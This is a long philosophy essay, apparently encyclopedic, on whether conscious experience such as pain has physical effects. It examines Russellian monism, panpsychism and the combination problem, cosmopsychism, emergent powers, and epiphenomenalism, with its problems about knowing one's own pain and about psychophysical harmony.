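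### Qualities that are also powers

If pain guarantees its effects by how it feels, it needs no separate law to produce them. Philosophers call a property of this kind a powerful quality. Coates (2026), reviewing Vassilis Livanios's book *The Metaphysics of Powerful Qualities*, associates this view mainly with C. B. Martin and John Heil. They hold that a quality (what something is like) and the corresponding power (what it can do) are a single property, so felt red and felt green could not swap powers.

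Mørch prefers to say that the quality is more basic and grounds the power, because knowing the quality leads to knowing the power, but not the reverse. Once Maya feels pain, she knows what it will make her try to do, but no description of what pain makes people do could have taught her how it feels.

The two versions treat the aspirin example differently. If the hurting is identical to a power, it is relevant whenever that power is. Identity physicalists say the same of the hurting and the neural property. Physicalists can also adopt powerful qualities themselves. *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Concepts, and the New Challenge to Physicalism* argues that doing so helps them explain how a physical concept and a concept drawn from experience can both reveal the nature of the same experience. Identifying the hurting with a power therefore gives little reason to prefer Russellian monism to physicalism.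 Mørch's more distinctive version implies that the headache has its power because it hurts, which is what a positive answer to the relevance question requires.

Alter and Coleman point out that a guarantee from feelings to powers would exclude only some of the troublesome worlds. It would exclude the swapped world, where felt red no longer grounds negative charge, but still allow the shared world, where felt green also grounds negative charge, and another world they describe, where charge has no ground at all. The guarantee would have to hold in both directions to exclude these worlds too, so that nothing could have negative charge without felt red.

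Howell says that a guarantee from the feeling to the power alone would probably be enough to defeat his argument, and there is good reason to agree. The power might also occur without the feeling, but this would not show that the feeling is irrelevant, just as the fact that ibuprofen relieves headaches does not show that aspirin has no effect. A one-way guarantee also prevents overdetermination by Bennett's test, because if pain cannot occur without the physical dispositions, it is only trivially true that pain would have moved the hand without them. But the guarantee must hold because of how pain feels, since two features can be inseparable even when only one of them is relevant to the effect.

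### What happens to zombies

Many philosophers became interested in Russellian monism because of an argument about zombies. In philosophy, a zombie is physically identical to a person but has no experience. A zombie world is physically identical to ours, but nobody in it experiences anything.

1. A zombie world is conceivable, meaning that reasoning alone cannot rule it out.
2. If a zombie world is conceivable, it is metaphysically possible.
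3. If a zombie world is metaphysically possible, physicalism is false, because the physical facts do not guarantee the facts about experience.

Howell argues that Russellian monists cannot rely on the zombie argument and also claim that experience is necessarily linked to physical powers. His version of the objection begins with an older argument, which goes back to Descartes, that experience could exist without anything physical because we can conceive of it doing so. Anyone who thinks that experience guarantees physical powers has to reject that argument. It would then be odd to trust the zombie argument, which also infers what is possible from what we can conceive.

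The conflict is more direct if the guarantee holds in both directions, because zombies are then impossible. A Russellian monist could say, as physicalists already do, that zombies only seem conceivable, or that they are conceivable but impossible. Howell sees no reason to find these answers more plausible coming from Russellian monists, and he adds that property dualists could also use a necessary link to give experience a causal role. He concludes that this form of Russellian monism may be coherent but has nothing to recommend it over the older theories.

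Alter and Coleman reply that Russellian monists never had to accept that zombies are possible. If a physical duplicate of our world includes the grounds of physical dispositions, then it contains experience, because on this theory the grounds are experiences or make up experiences when arranged in the right way. Russellian monists can still use a weaker premise against physicalists, that zombies would be possible if there were no such grounds. Many physicalists have to deny this because they think structure and dispositions are enough for experience.

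The weaker premise preserves the argument against those physicalists, but it is harder to assess than the original. If the link between powers and feelings is necessary, a world with our physical dispositions but no feelings to ground them is impossible. The premise is then about what would be true if something impossible were the case, and it is unclear how anyone could check it.

Alter and Coleman also explain why zombies might seem conceivable even if they are not. Someone who knows little geometry may think they can imagine a right-angled triangle with sides of three, four and six metres, because they don't see that the third side has to be five. Similarly, people who imagine zombies know almost nothing about the grounds of physical dispositions, so they can't see whether those dispositions could occur without experience. If they understood the grounds, they might find zombies as absurd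 as round squares.

Physicalists who don't believe in such grounds cannot give this explanation, but they can still appeal to undiscovered physical facts. Alter and Chalmers have argued that this would not help, because further facts about structure and dispositions would leave the same gap between the physical description and experience. If they are right, the appeal to ignorance gives Russellian monists an advantage over physicalists, and Howell is wrong to treat the two as equally placed. Hashemi, who instead thinks zombies seem conceivable because we have two separate ways of conceiving one property, finds the appeal to ignorance puzzling. He asks how people could seem to conceive so clearly of something inconceivable. The triangle shows that this can happen, although in that case a short proof exposes the mistake, and nobody has a comparable proof about zombies.

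The appeal to ignorance does not undermine Mørch's argument, even though that argument also relies on what we can conceive. People who feel pain know how it feels, so they can reasonably trust their judgement that pain could not make anyone pursue it for its own sake. They have less reason to trust their judgement that the dispositions in their neurons could exist without pain, because they do not know what grounds those dispositions.

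But the reply has a drawback, which Alter and Coleman partly acknowledge. Philosophers hoped Russellian monism would make consciousness easier to investigate, and it is less likely to do so if its defence depends on properties nobody understands. Ignorance of these properties also weakens the causal claim about particles. Someone who does not know what an electron's ground is like has no positive reason to believe that electrons repel one another because of how that ground feels.

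## Checking whether the answer reaches human experience

Suppose every electron in the woman's brain repels its neighbours partly because of what it feels like to be that electron. Her headache might still have no effects, since no electron has that headache. Panpsychists therefore need a further step from the experiences of particles to those of people.

### What the experiences of particles explain

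Panpsychists admit that conscious electrons sound absurd. Many argue that the theory makes up for this by giving experience a place among physical causes, which they think dualists cannot do without giving up the causal closure of the physical. Baysan argues that panpsychists have no such advantage over dualists.

The panpsychist explanation begins with what Baysan calls the basing claim, that the experiences of particles ground the particles' powers. This may give particles' experiences a causal role, but people reject epiphenomenalism because they believe that pain makes them flinch and thirst makes them drink. The basing claim doesn't cover human pain, so a panpsychist who stops there has given it no more of a causal role than an epiphenomenalist does. Interactionist dualists do better on this point, since they hold that a person's pain itself acts on the brain.

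Baysan then turns the exclusion argument against panpsychists. For them, closure means that every caused physical event has a sufficient cause in the experiences of particles, or in some arrangement of them. The woman's headache is distinct from those experiences. So if the exclusion principle holds and the movement of her hand is not overdetermined, her headache did not cause it.

Panpsychists cannot easily reject the principles behind this argument, because they use the same ones against dualists. They need closure to rule out interactionism, and the exclusion principle to show that dualists who accept closure are left with epiphenomenalism.

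### Whether causal power can be inherited

Alter and Coleman hold that human experiences inherit their causal power from the hidden grounds that constitute them. They do not try to explain how, and they accept that there may be no adequate explanation. Their opponent Howell grants the point for the sake of argument, so they did not need to settle it in their reply to him.

Baysan thinks the appeal to inheritance helps dualists just as much. If distinct sufficient causes always compete, the particles' experiences leave nothing for the headache to cause. If they do not always compete, the exclusion argument no longer refutes dualism. Dualists could then say that pain inherits its power from brain events through the laws linking the two. Those laws are contingent, but Alter and Coleman themselves argue that a contingent law is enough to make an electron's experience relevant to what the electron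 does.

The comparison is not quite fair. On the Russellian view, an electron's experience explains its power to repel. On the dualist's view, brain activity produces pain, and by-products do not usually share the powers of whatever produced them. Smoke, for instance, does not share a fire's power to melt wax. But this difference does little to help panpsychists. On their view, the experiences of particles explain human pain, so they too have to show that it is more than a by-product.

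In *Emergent Panpsychism*, Bruentrup (2026) objects to the word "inheritance" because an heir can use what they receive. If the particles already cause everything, the person they make up has nothing left to cause. He concedes that the person would have the particles' causal power if the two were identical, because a thing cannot compete with itself, and that a relation almost as strong as identity might also be enough.

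### Three exclusion problems

Baysan distinguishes three ways in which one property might leave another with nothing to do. Each needs its own reply.

| What might be idle | What might exclude it | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| A disposition, such as charge | The experience that grounds it | Dispositions and their grounds do not compete, as with a vase's fragility and its molecular structure |
| The experience that grounds a disposition | The disposition | Alter and Coleman: a ground can help to produce an effect even if the law that gives it this role is contingent |
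| A human experience | The experiences of particles | Particles' experiences constitute human ones |

Baysan finds Alter and Coleman's reply plausible for the problem it addresses, which concerns charges and their grounds. But the dualist's original difficulty was about human pain and a sufficient cause at a lower level. Panpsychists face that difficulty too, and only the reply about constitution addresses it. They could avoid all three problems by rejecting the exclusion principle, but then they would lose their case against dualism.

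### The argument from constitution

Bricks arranged in the right way constitute a house, and that arrangement cannot exist without a house. Baysan sets out a five-step argument available to panpsychists who think human experience arises in a similar way.

1. The basic non-dispositional properties are the experiences of particles.
2. These experiences have effects, because they ground the particles' dispositions.
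3. So some experiences, those of particles, have effects.
4. The experiences of particles constitute human experiences.
5. So human experiences have effects too.

Baysan objects that the effects are of different sizes. The third step is about effects such as one electron pushing another away, but the conclusion has to cover a hand closing on a tablet. Panpsychists can reasonably answer that the closing of a hand is plausibly nothing more than the movements of its particles, so whatever causes all those movements closes the hand. Whether the headache is among the causes depends on the fourth step.

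Baysan also objects that panpsychists do not explain how electrons' experiences constitute human experience. Constitution cannot be identity, because panpsychists themselves say that an electron's experience is nothing like a human one. It must be some looser relation, and nobody can say why it holds between electrons' feelings and a headache. Dualists also leave their laws unexplained, so Baysan concludes that panpsychism is at best equal to dualism.

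This seems too generous to dualists. If they give pain a causal role through its own special laws, they have to give up closure, whereas constitution is compatible with closure. Constitution also passes Bennett's test for overdetermination, because it ties the headache to the particles' experiences by necessity and not merely by a law.

Baysan's point is harder to answer. Panpsychists usually list mental causation as an advantage of their theory, and treat it as a separate difficulty that nobody knows how small experiences could make up, or constitute, large ones. But if the causal explanation depends on constitution, panpsychists cannot claim the advantage until they have solved the difficulty.

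### Billiard balls and headaches

Chalmers (2013), in *Panpsychism and Panprotopsychism*, defends constitution with the example of a billiard ball. The ball moves another ball, and so do the particles that make it up, yet nobody thinks these causes compete. He concludes that the exclusion principle should apply only to causes independent of one another. When one cause constitutes another, the overdetermination is "benign". If the experiences of particles constitute the woman's headache, the headache can share their causal power.

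This reply preserves causal closure as long as "physical" covers the hidden grounds as well as the dispositions that physicists describe. Physicalists can easily give the same reply by saying that neurons constitute the headache. A dualist could give it only by accepting that something physical constitutes pain, or at least guarantees it in every possible world.

The billiard ball is a persuasive example because anyone who knew where its particles were and how they held together could work out where it would go. Nobody can work out a headache from the feelings of electrons, and William James doubted that anyone ever could. He imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence and packing them together. However hard each man thinks of his word, nobody thinks of the whole sentence. James argued that a hundred feelings likewise remain separate, and that if a hundred-and-first appeared,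 it would be "a totally new fact".

Philosophers call this the combination problem. Chalmers, in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, divides it into three:

- Subjects: how could many experiencers make up a single one?
- Qualities: physicists recognise only a handful of basic properties, so there are presumably few basic feelings. How could so few yield every colour, smell and pain?
- Structure: the headache may feel like one dull ache behind the eyes, while the brain activity involves vast numbers of cells. If the particles' experiences are arranged as the particles are, why does the headache not feel like that arrangement?

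The problem about subjects leads to an argument against constitution. Chalmers observes that for any group of subjects, it seems conceivable that they exist, with all their experiences, and that no further subject does. If the group includes every particle in the universe, it seems we can conceive of a world with the same physics and particle experiences as ours in which no person feels anything. He calls the people in this world panpsychist zombies. If such a world is possible, a hand closes on an aspirin there without any headache, and the woman's headache in our world seems to play no part in causing her hand to move.

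Panpsychists who used ordinary zombies to reject physicalism cannot easily dismiss this argument. They can reply that people know almost nothing about what electrons feel, so they cannot tell whether those feelings could occur without a headache. Chalmers has some sympathy with this reply. But Alter and Coleman make the same appeal to ignorance about ordinary zombies, and it gives no positive reason to believe that constitution holds.

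Chalmers considers whether a person's experience might be the experience of one fundamental thing, such as a quark in the brain. This would avoid the combination problem, since nothing would have to combine. It would also preserve causal closure, and a dualist could not give the same answer. But quarks of the same kind are physically alike, so on the Russellian view they should have the same experiences, and quarks all over the universe would have the woman's headache. A large system of entangled particles in the brain would be a better candidate, because some physicists treat an entangled system as a single fundamental thing. However, there is no sign that entanglement in the brain is stable enough.

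### Combining qualities without combining subjects

Benovsky agrees that points of view cannot merge into a larger point of view, but he thinks qualities can combine. He borrows an example from Coleman, in which small dabs of paint, placed side by side or blended, make up a complex picture. To avoid combining subjects, he denies that a self is anything more than experiences. Some philosophers think there are no tables, only atoms arranged "tablewise". Benovsky similarly holds that a self is many experiences arranged in a certain way, and that "I" is a plural term, like "the crew".

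Benovsky does not apply this idea to the exclusion problem, but it suggests an answer to Baysan. The headache is unlike any single electron's experience, so it is not identical to any one of them. It could still be identical to all of them together, as a crew is identical to its members. When a crew sails a ship, the sailors' work does not exclude the crew's. On this account a panpsychist could keep closure for whole events, although Benovsky gives it up. A dualist could not adopt the account while still treating pain as something new.

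The painting is a weaker model than it seems because it depends on a viewer. Dabs of paint form a picture for someone who sees them together, and James held that sums exist only for such a bystander. Nobody views a headache this way, especially on Benovsky's theory, which has no self apart from the experiences. Benovsky still has to explain why many faint qualities in one head amount to a single pain rather than remaining separate.

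*Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* defends a more radical view, panqualityism, on which the basic qualities are not experiences and have no subjects. This avoids the problem of how small subjects combine, because there are none. But panqualityists then have to explain how a quality that nobody feels becomes painful, the same difficulty that neutral monists have with an ache.

### Starting from the whole cosmos

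Cosmopsychists reverse the order of explanation by taking the universe as a whole to be the basic subject. Many add that people's experiences exist because of the universe's experience. If the universe's experience also grounds every physical disposition, causal closure is preserved and human experience doesn't require smaller minds to combine.

However, the exclusion problem returns between the universe's experience and the woman's. If the universe's experience is enough to move her hand, her headache seems to play no part in moving it. A cosmopsychist can answer that the headache belongs to the universe's experience as a ripple belongs to a lake. When a ripple rocks a boat, the lake and the ripple are not rival causes, because the ripple is just the lake moving in that place. Dualists cannot say this about pain and the brain, since they do not think that pain is just a state of the brain.

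But unlike a ripple, the woman has a point of view. She feels her own headache and not her sister's, while the universe's experience would presumably include both. Chalmers calls the task of explaining how one subject could give rise to many limited ones the decomposition problem, and judges it as hard as the combination problem. Identifying each person with the universe would not help, because the two sisters would then be one subject with one set of experiences.

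### Powers that first appear in brains

Human experience could inherit causal power through constitution, whether from particles or from the cosmos, only if experience at that level has causal power. Howell uses his three worlds to argue that what an electron's experience is like makes no difference to what the electron does, and he then extends this conclusion to people.

1. If the way particles' experiences feel has no effect on what particles do, the feel of human experiences composed of them can have effects only if new causal powers emerge in complex things.
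2. New powers of this kind would violate closure.
3. Closure holds.
4. Therefore, if the way particles' experiences feel has no effects, the way human experiences feel has none either.

Howell considers the first premise true by definition. He adds that panpsychists would have no advantage over dualists if they rejected the second or the third, because dualists could then appeal to new powers too. Baysan and Howell object to different parts of the same explanation. For Baysan, the headache may have no effects even if electrons' feelings do, while Howell argues that the headache can't have effects if those feelings have none.

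The argument also affects Mørch's case for the power of pain, which relies on what human pain is like. Either particles' feelings already have powers that could make up the power of pain, or that power is new. Chalmers reports that Mørch has defended emergent panpsychism, the view that human experiences arise from the experiences of particles without being constituted by them.

Bruentrup uses cellular automata to explain how new powers could arise. These are grids of cells in which a rule fixes each cell's next state from the present states of its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life, five live cells can form a "glider", which regains its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. The glider seems to travel, but the rule for single cells fixes everything it does. Bruentrup asks us to imagine a much larger pattern that makes nearby cells depart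 slightly from the rule. It would have a power that nobody could predict by studying cells one at a time. If people are like that pattern, the woman can move her hand in a way that her particles alone would not have moved it.

Bruentrup's proposal gives up closure. He suggests that if the basic rules involve chance, a large pattern could alter the probabilities slightly without breaking any rule, but altering the probabilities still violates probabilistic closure. Entanglement, one of his possible examples from physics, does not avoid this problem, because quantum theory already accounts for entanglement.

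A dualist could adopt the whole proposal. Bruentrup replies that the views still differ, because dualists need experience to emerge from matter that has none, while on his view only new subjects emerge, from things that already have experience. That may be a good reason to prefer panpsychism's account of where experience comes from, but it does not bear on what pain does. Bruentrup also admits that new subjects with new powers would not settle the question of relevance, and thinks that no theory of mind has a fully convincing answer to it. The woman might be a new agent who moves her own hand, but her pain might still matter no more to the movement than the loudness of a gunshot matters to the victim's death.

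## Accepting that experience has no physical effects

Some philosophers accept that the hurting plays no part in moving the hand, a view called epiphenomenalism. Few people find it attractive. Robinson (2003) defends it in *Epiphenomenalism, Naturally*, after quoting Anthony Rudd's description of it as "characteristically a theory of last resort".

Robinson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on epiphenomenalism describes a medical case that impressed T. H. Huxley. A soldier, Sergeant F., had survived a shot that fractured his skull. Once or twice a month he spent a day apparently feeling nothing, not even pins or shocks, yet he sang, wrote a letter, and aimed and fired his cane as if it were a rifle. Huxley thought the man might be unconscious throughout, though he admitted that there could be no direct evidence of this. Even if Huxley was right, the case shows only that complicated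 behaviour can occur without experience. Experience might still contribute to behaviour when it is present.

### From physical priority to inert feelings

Spinoza gave the two aspects equal standing. If a dual-aspect monist gives priority to the physical aspect instead, the hurting seems to lose any role in moving the hand:

1. The headache hurts because of what the neurons do, and the neurons owe none of their powers to the hurting.
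2. The hurting is not neural activity under another name, or a less detailed description of it.
3. The neural aspect is enough for the headache to move the woman's hand.
4. If one aspect is enough for an effect, a distinct aspect can contribute only by sharing the first aspect's powers, by being their source, or by overdetermining the effect.
5. The second premise rules out sharing, the first rules out being the source, and overdetermination would have to be systematic. So the hurting contributes nothing.

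The feeling of pain could depend on physical states and still have physical effects if it were just those states. A brick's hardness, for example, depends on how its molecules bond, but it still helps to break a window because it is nothing more than that bonding. Experience could also have physical effects if it were irreducible and the source of physical powers, as Russellian monists hold. A theory on which the physical is prior and experience is irreducible can give neither explanation. Its defenders could still claim that brains produce feelings with new powers, but they would then have to reject the third premise.

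Robinson also cites the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who noted that even a simple sensation accompanies very complicated nerve processes. The causes of behaviour are complicated neural events too. If the sensation affected behaviour, something simple would have to produce complex brain activity, which the complex activity already there seems able to produce. It is therefore simpler to suppose that the sensation has no physical effects, but simple causes can have complex effects, so this adds only a little to the argument from closure.

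### By-products and aspects

Property dualists who accept epiphenomenalism usually treat the feeling of pain as a by-product that brain activity produces under a law of nature. In *Epiphenomenalism from the Causal Exclusion Problem*, Khan (2023) tries to avoid treating the feeling as a by-product while still accepting that it has no physical effects, and calls this view dual-aspect epiphenomenalism.

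In Khan's example, Max is smelling perfume. The relevant state of his nervous system consists of a set of property instances, meaning particular cases of properties such as charge. Someone who observes Max's brain encounters these instances in their physical mode. Max has the same instances in their felt mode, and this is the smell. Khan's account is meant to add no new property instances, whereas a property dualist would count the smell as a further one. "Neutral" is only a way of talking about Max's state without specifying either mode, and doesn't refer to a third thing beneath them.

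| | A property dualist's by-product | An inert aspect |
|---|---|---|
| What the hurting is | A further property of the brain event | The felt mode of the brain state |
| Why it occurs | Brain activity produces it under a law | The brain state determines it at the same moment |
| How it could be absent | The law could fail while the brain stayed the same | The brain state would have to be different |
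| Its physical effects | None | None |

Khan compares the timing to a metal ball smashing a boulder. The ball causes the rubble, and the rubble has its colour because of what it is now like, not because the ball separately causes the colour. Likewise, an earlier brain event causes the present brain state, which has its felt aspect without any further causal step. *An exclusion problem for epiphenomenalist dualism* (2020) uses symmetries in how physical states determine one another to argue that by-product theories face an exclusion problem of their own. Khan's account may help with this problem, which concerns the causes of experience, because it denies that the hurting is an effect at all.

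By-products are also easier to test for effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober about mice, whose genes affect both their own tails and those of their offspring. Biologists can cut the parents' tails without changing their genes and find that the offspring's tails are no shorter, so the length of the parents' tails has no influence. Nobody could do this with inseparable aspects, because removing the hurting would change the neural aspect too. Shapiro and Sober conclude that it makes no sense to demand that a mental property add something beyond its neural basis. Like the inseparability of Hashemi's aspects, this conclusion is not evidence that the hurting does anything.

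In other passages, however, Khan treats felt qualities as an additional categorical property that, unlike charge, gives its bearer no powers. These qualities arise from "proto-phenomenal" features of matter, which also have no powers. Such features are hard to distinguish from the extra properties that property dualists posit. Khan also remarks that a zombie world would match ours in all the properties physicists describe and in their categorical basis, which suggests that one mode can exist without the other.

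Suppose that Khan gave up these passages and held that the smell consists of the same property instances that move Max's body. Those instances have effects, so Khan would need a reason to say that they act only in virtue of their physical mode. The available reason is that the physical description already accounts for everything they do. This supports physical priority if one description can be complete while the other adds nothing, but it does not explain how two modes of the same instances could differ so sharply in what they contribute.

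Restricting experience to brains and similar systems has a further drawback. Benovsky thought it would "spoil the monistic idea", because most of the world would then have only one aspect. Khan accepts this loss of unity to avoid attributing feelings to electrons.

### Acting because it hurts

Many people find epiphenomenalism unbelievable. Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* quotes Jerry Fodor, who wrote that if his itching were not causally responsible for his scratching, it would be "the end of the world". One worry behind this reaction is that people would not be agents. They would watch their bodies act and mistakenly think they were in charge.

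Baysan, who is not an epiphenomenalist, replies that this objection works only against the most extreme version of the view. An epiphenomenalist can deny effects to all mental states or only to some of their features, such as how they feel. They can deny effects of every kind or only physical ones. They can also deny that mental events are causes at all, or only that they are causes in virtue of being mental. These three choices give eight versions. In Khan's version, the woman's headache still moves her hand, and Khan denies only that the hurting is relevant.

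Baysan describes Hilda, who touches a hot stove. Pulling her hand away is a reflex, so it tells us little about agency. A moment later she decides to run cold water over the burn, and does so. Baysan argues that this is still her action if her pain experience caused it, even if the painfulness of the experience played no part. In general, an agent's mental states must cause what the agent does, but not every feature of those states has to play a part in causing it.

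This is a good defence of agency, but Hilda would still be mistaken about her reasons. She would say that she used the water because her hand hurt, when the pain had not caused her to use it. Baysan accepts this and points out that people are often wrong about why they act. But those mistakes are occasional, whereas on this view people would be wrong whenever they explained an action by how something felt. The defence also conflicts with a standard theory of action, on which mental states must cause actions in virtue of their content. That theory mainly concerns beliefs and desires, so someone who thinks that only feelings lack physical effects could still accept the theory.

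Khan tries to preserve ordinary explanations by paraphrasing them. When people say that the smell of garlic made a man wince, they use the smell to pick out the brain state that made him wince. Similarly, "the man in the red hat started the fight" can be true even though the hat had nothing to do with it. The paraphrase works for "she took an aspirin because of her headache" but less well for "she took it because it hurt", where the speaker is also claiming that a particular feature of the cause mattered.

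Two interpretations of Benjamin Libet's timing experiments disagree about when the brain settles on a movement, but neither shows whether the felt aspect of an urge is inert. In the 1980s, Libet asked people to move whenever they felt the urge, and to use a clock-like dial to report when the urge came. They reported it about 200 milliseconds before moving, but a build-up of electrical brain activity called the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before that. Many people concluded that the brain had started the movement before the person consciously wanted to move. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, instead models the build-up as random fluctuations in neural activity that lead to a movement when they cross a threshold. Averaging many recordings that end at such a crossing can make the fluctuations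 look like steady preparation. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes a test in which an unpredictable sound told people to press a button. A similar build-up preceded the fastest presses and began well before the sound, when the people were not preparing to move. On this interpretation, the brain settles on a movement much later than Libet thought. On a dual-aspect view, however, the urge has a neural side that occurs at the same time. That side would be too late to start the movement whenever the urge was, and an urge that came early enough might still have acted only through its neural side.

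### Knowing that it hurts

If the hurting is inert, the woman's neural activity is enough to make her tell her sister that her head hurts, and the hurting plays no part. It is then unclear how she knows that she is in pain. Epiphenomenalists would also apparently write the same defences of their view even if they had no experiences. Chalmers discusses the difficulty in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) as the paradox of phenomenal judgement. Critics call the view self-stultifying, because accepting it seems to remove any grounds for thinking it true.

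Robinson replies by considering how such knowledge would work if pain did have effects. Suppose a brain event causes the pain, the pain causes a second brain event, and the second causes a third, which produces the woman's words. Nothing about the third event reveals that a pain occurred two steps earlier. Robinson suggests that it conveys knowledge of the pain because it would not be occurring unless the pain had just occurred. But the same dependence can hold if the first brain event causes the pain and, separately, the events that lead to the words. Epiphenomenalists and interactionists would then be equally entitled to claim knowledge of the pain.

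Two clocks set by the same radio signal illustrate the reply. Someone who looks at one clock can know what the other shows, although neither affects the other. But relying on one clock to tell what the other shows is reasonable only if there is some evidence that the other also receives the signal, which a person can get by looking at both. The woman cannot check her brain's reports against her pains in the same way, because any record of the comparison would be another product of her brain.

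Michael Pauen makes a similar objection. Even if the woman knows what she feels now, she needs memories of earlier pains to establish that pains regularly accompany certain brain events. If pains have no effects, those memories would be the same whether or not the pains occurred. Alexander Staudacher answers that we know about tables and chairs even though we can't prove that we aren't brains in vats. This is a fair reply to a demand for certainty, but tables normally help to cause our beliefs about them, whereas epiphenomenalists deny that pains leave traces in memory. *In Defence of the Self-Stultification Objection* (De Brigard, 2014) also resists Robinson's attempts to show that rival theories are no better off, and argues that Robinson still bears the burden of proof.

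Robinson has a better answer to the objection that epiphenomenalists cannot know about other people's pain. The woman's sister has a body much like hers, and similar causes usually have similar effects. If a blow to the head makes one of them hurt, it probably makes the other hurt too. Robinson argues that this inference is safer than inferring a similar cause from similar behaviour, because different causes can produce the same behaviour. The argument works only if the woman knows about her own pain, however.

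### Reliable reports without mental causes

Reports of pain may be reliable even if pain does not cause them. In a computer game, a monster may seem to blow up a wall, although the machine's electrical states produce everything on the screen. It is still no mystery why the wall falls when the monster attacks, because someone who understood the hardware and the program could work out from the electrical states where the monster was and what would happen to the wall. The game depends on the hardware in an intelligible way, so no extra law has to connect the two.

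If pain depended on the brain in the same way, anyone who understood both could see why the brain state that makes the woman say "my head hurts" is also a state of pain. Her report would be reliable whether or not the pain itself had any effects. The evolution of pain would also be easier to explain, because selection for the brain state would bring the pain with it.

Giving experience a causal role makes our reports of it reliable only if there is also an intelligible connection between the experience and the physical process. Suppose Russellian monists are right that experiences ground physical powers, and imagine a man whose brain is physically like other people's but who experiences only shades of grey. He insists that his world is full of vivid colours. His grey experiences ground the processes that make him say this, so experience helps to cause a false report. Russellian monists who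 think such a man is possible must explain why our own reports are more accurate than his. They face much the same problem about knowledge as epiphenomenalists, even though they give experience physical effects.

A dual-aspect epiphenomenalist cannot easily adopt this defence. If someone could work out the hurting from the neural activity, as they can work out the monster's position from the hardware, there would be little reason to call the hurting irreducible. The defence suits physicalists who identify pain by its role, as a state that follows injury and leads to avoidance and complaint. It is easy to understand how neurons could fill that role but much harder to see why filling it should hurt, which is why dual-aspect monists doubt that the felt side reduces to the neural side.

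They can reply that the woman does not have to infer her pain, because she is directly acquainted with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Chalmers, on which an experience is part of the belief about it and so helps to justify that belief without causing it. The woman's pain is part of her belief that her head hurts, so a zombie who said the same words would have a different belief. Baysan agrees that this position is consistent, as long as its defenders do not also explain acquaintance as a causal relation.

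Acquaintance plausibly explains what the woman knows while her head hurts, but it helps less with memory. By evening the pain has gone, so it can no longer be part of her belief about the afternoon. Khan suggests that remembering an experience reactivates the neural state that had it, which brings some of the feeling back. But whether the revived feeling resembles the original depends on a reliable link between feelings and neural states, which is what Pauen asked epiphenomenalists to establish. Acquaintance also makes no difference to what anyone says. A zombie philosopher would claim just as firmly to be acquainted with pain, so the claim gives listeners no evidence of acquaintance.

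### Why harmful things hurt

William James argued in 1879 that epiphenomenalists cannot explain why harmful things tend to feel bad and useful things tend to feel good. Natural selection depends on what animals do. If feelings have no physical effects, an animal that enjoyed burns but still pulled away from fire would leave as many offspring as one that suffered, so selection could not have favoured suffering over enjoyment. The match between feelings and their usefulness would be an unexplained coincidence.

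In reply to the general argument from evolution, Frank Jackson argued that some features are by-products of useful ones. Polar bears have heavy coats because thick, warm coats help them to survive, although the weight itself does not. Experience might likewise be a by-product of useful brain processes. But as Khan notes, this explains why there could be inert experiences, not why they suit the processes they accompany. A thick coat has to be heavy because of what it is made of, whereas nobody has shown that the neural activity behind avoidance has to feel unpleasant.

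Robinson offers a more detailed answer, based on two systems in the brain. Sensory systems distinguish things such as sweetness and heat, and a reward system makes an animal repeat or avoid what it has just done. Both affect behaviour, so natural selection can connect them, for example by making sugar activate the reward system. Robinson then proposes that "pleasure" refers to whatever feeling the reward system produces when it makes an animal repeat an action. Useful things would therefore be pleasant in any world where natural selection had connected the two systems in this way.

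This explains why the word "pleasure" applies to the feelings that accompany useful things, but James was asking about the feelings themselves. Suppose that in some world, whenever an animal eats, its reward system produces the feeling we have during a bad toothache. On Robinson's proposal, that feeling counts as pleasure there, because it accompanies behavior that the animal repeats. Anyone who thinks the feeling would still be awful will want to know why our world is not like that.

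Khan answers that no coincidence needs explaining, because the hurting is the felt side of a state whose physical side already includes a tendency towards avoidance. This answer is not available to a by-product theory, which relies on separate laws. But Khan still has to explain why the felt side of avoidance is unpleasant. If the same physical side could have been felt as pleasure, or not felt at all, then calling the feeling its expression does not rule out a mismatch. Khan attributes the character of each feeling to the proto-phenomenal features of matter and the organisation of the brain, but does not show how they would yield hurting in particular.

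### Whether a common cause explains the fit

James's question applies to more than pleasure and pain. Cutter and Crummett, in *Psychophysical Harmony*, distinguish two ways in which experiences suit the physical states that accompany them:

- Normative harmony: people behave in ways that their experiences give them reason to behave. Pain gives the woman a reason to get rid of it, and the accompanying brain state makes her try. The experience of seeing a round object gives her reason to believe that something round is there, and she shapes her hand to grasp it.
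- Semantic harmony: what people say about their experiences tends to be true. They say that seeing red is more like seeing orange than like seeing green, and it is.

An epiphenomenalist can explain why an experience and a behaviour occur together by saying that a brain state causes both. Cutter and Crummett reply by comparing two machines that print words and make sounds. The first always makes a crunching sound before printing "HIGH" and a soft buzz before printing "LOUD". The second makes a high-pitched sound before "HIGH" and a loud one before "LOUD". An internal mechanism could produce either machine's pairings. It could explain why the first machine's words and sounds go together, but its existence alone would not explain why the second machine's sounds fit the meanings of its words.

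Part of the fit between experiences and reports may come from language. If ripe tomatoes had always given everyone the experience that grass now gives them, people would have called that experience "red", and their reports would still be true. But this does not explain why their judgements about similarity are true. If brains were linked to experiences in a way that swapped the experiences of red and orange but changed nothing else, people would still make the same comparisons between colours, and some would be false.

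Cutter and Crummett imagine a mind without a body that has exactly the experiences of someone under torture. Its suffering leads to no bodily avoidance but still seems terrible. They use this example against the view that pain is bad only because it makes people avoid things. If that view were right, the fit between pain's badness and avoidance would follow automatically. The example is persuasive about the badness of pain, but it assumes that pain could feel the same without any of its usual physical connections, which some physicalists deny.

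Philosophers who reject epiphenomenalism also have to explain the fit. If pain affects the brain, the laws could have made it drive people towards whatever hurts them. If hidden experiences ground physical powers, different experiences could have grounded the same powers. Cutter and Crummett extend the argument to physicalism. They accept that if pain is identical to the state that produces avoidance, the identity explains the fit. But physicalism by itself implies only that pain is some physical or functional state, and they see no reason to have expected it to be this one. The hypothesis that somebody designed the link predicts a good fit, so they count the discovery that pain is this state as evidence for design over physicalism. Physicalists who think that what pain does determines what it is can reject this, because they deny that pain could have been any other state.

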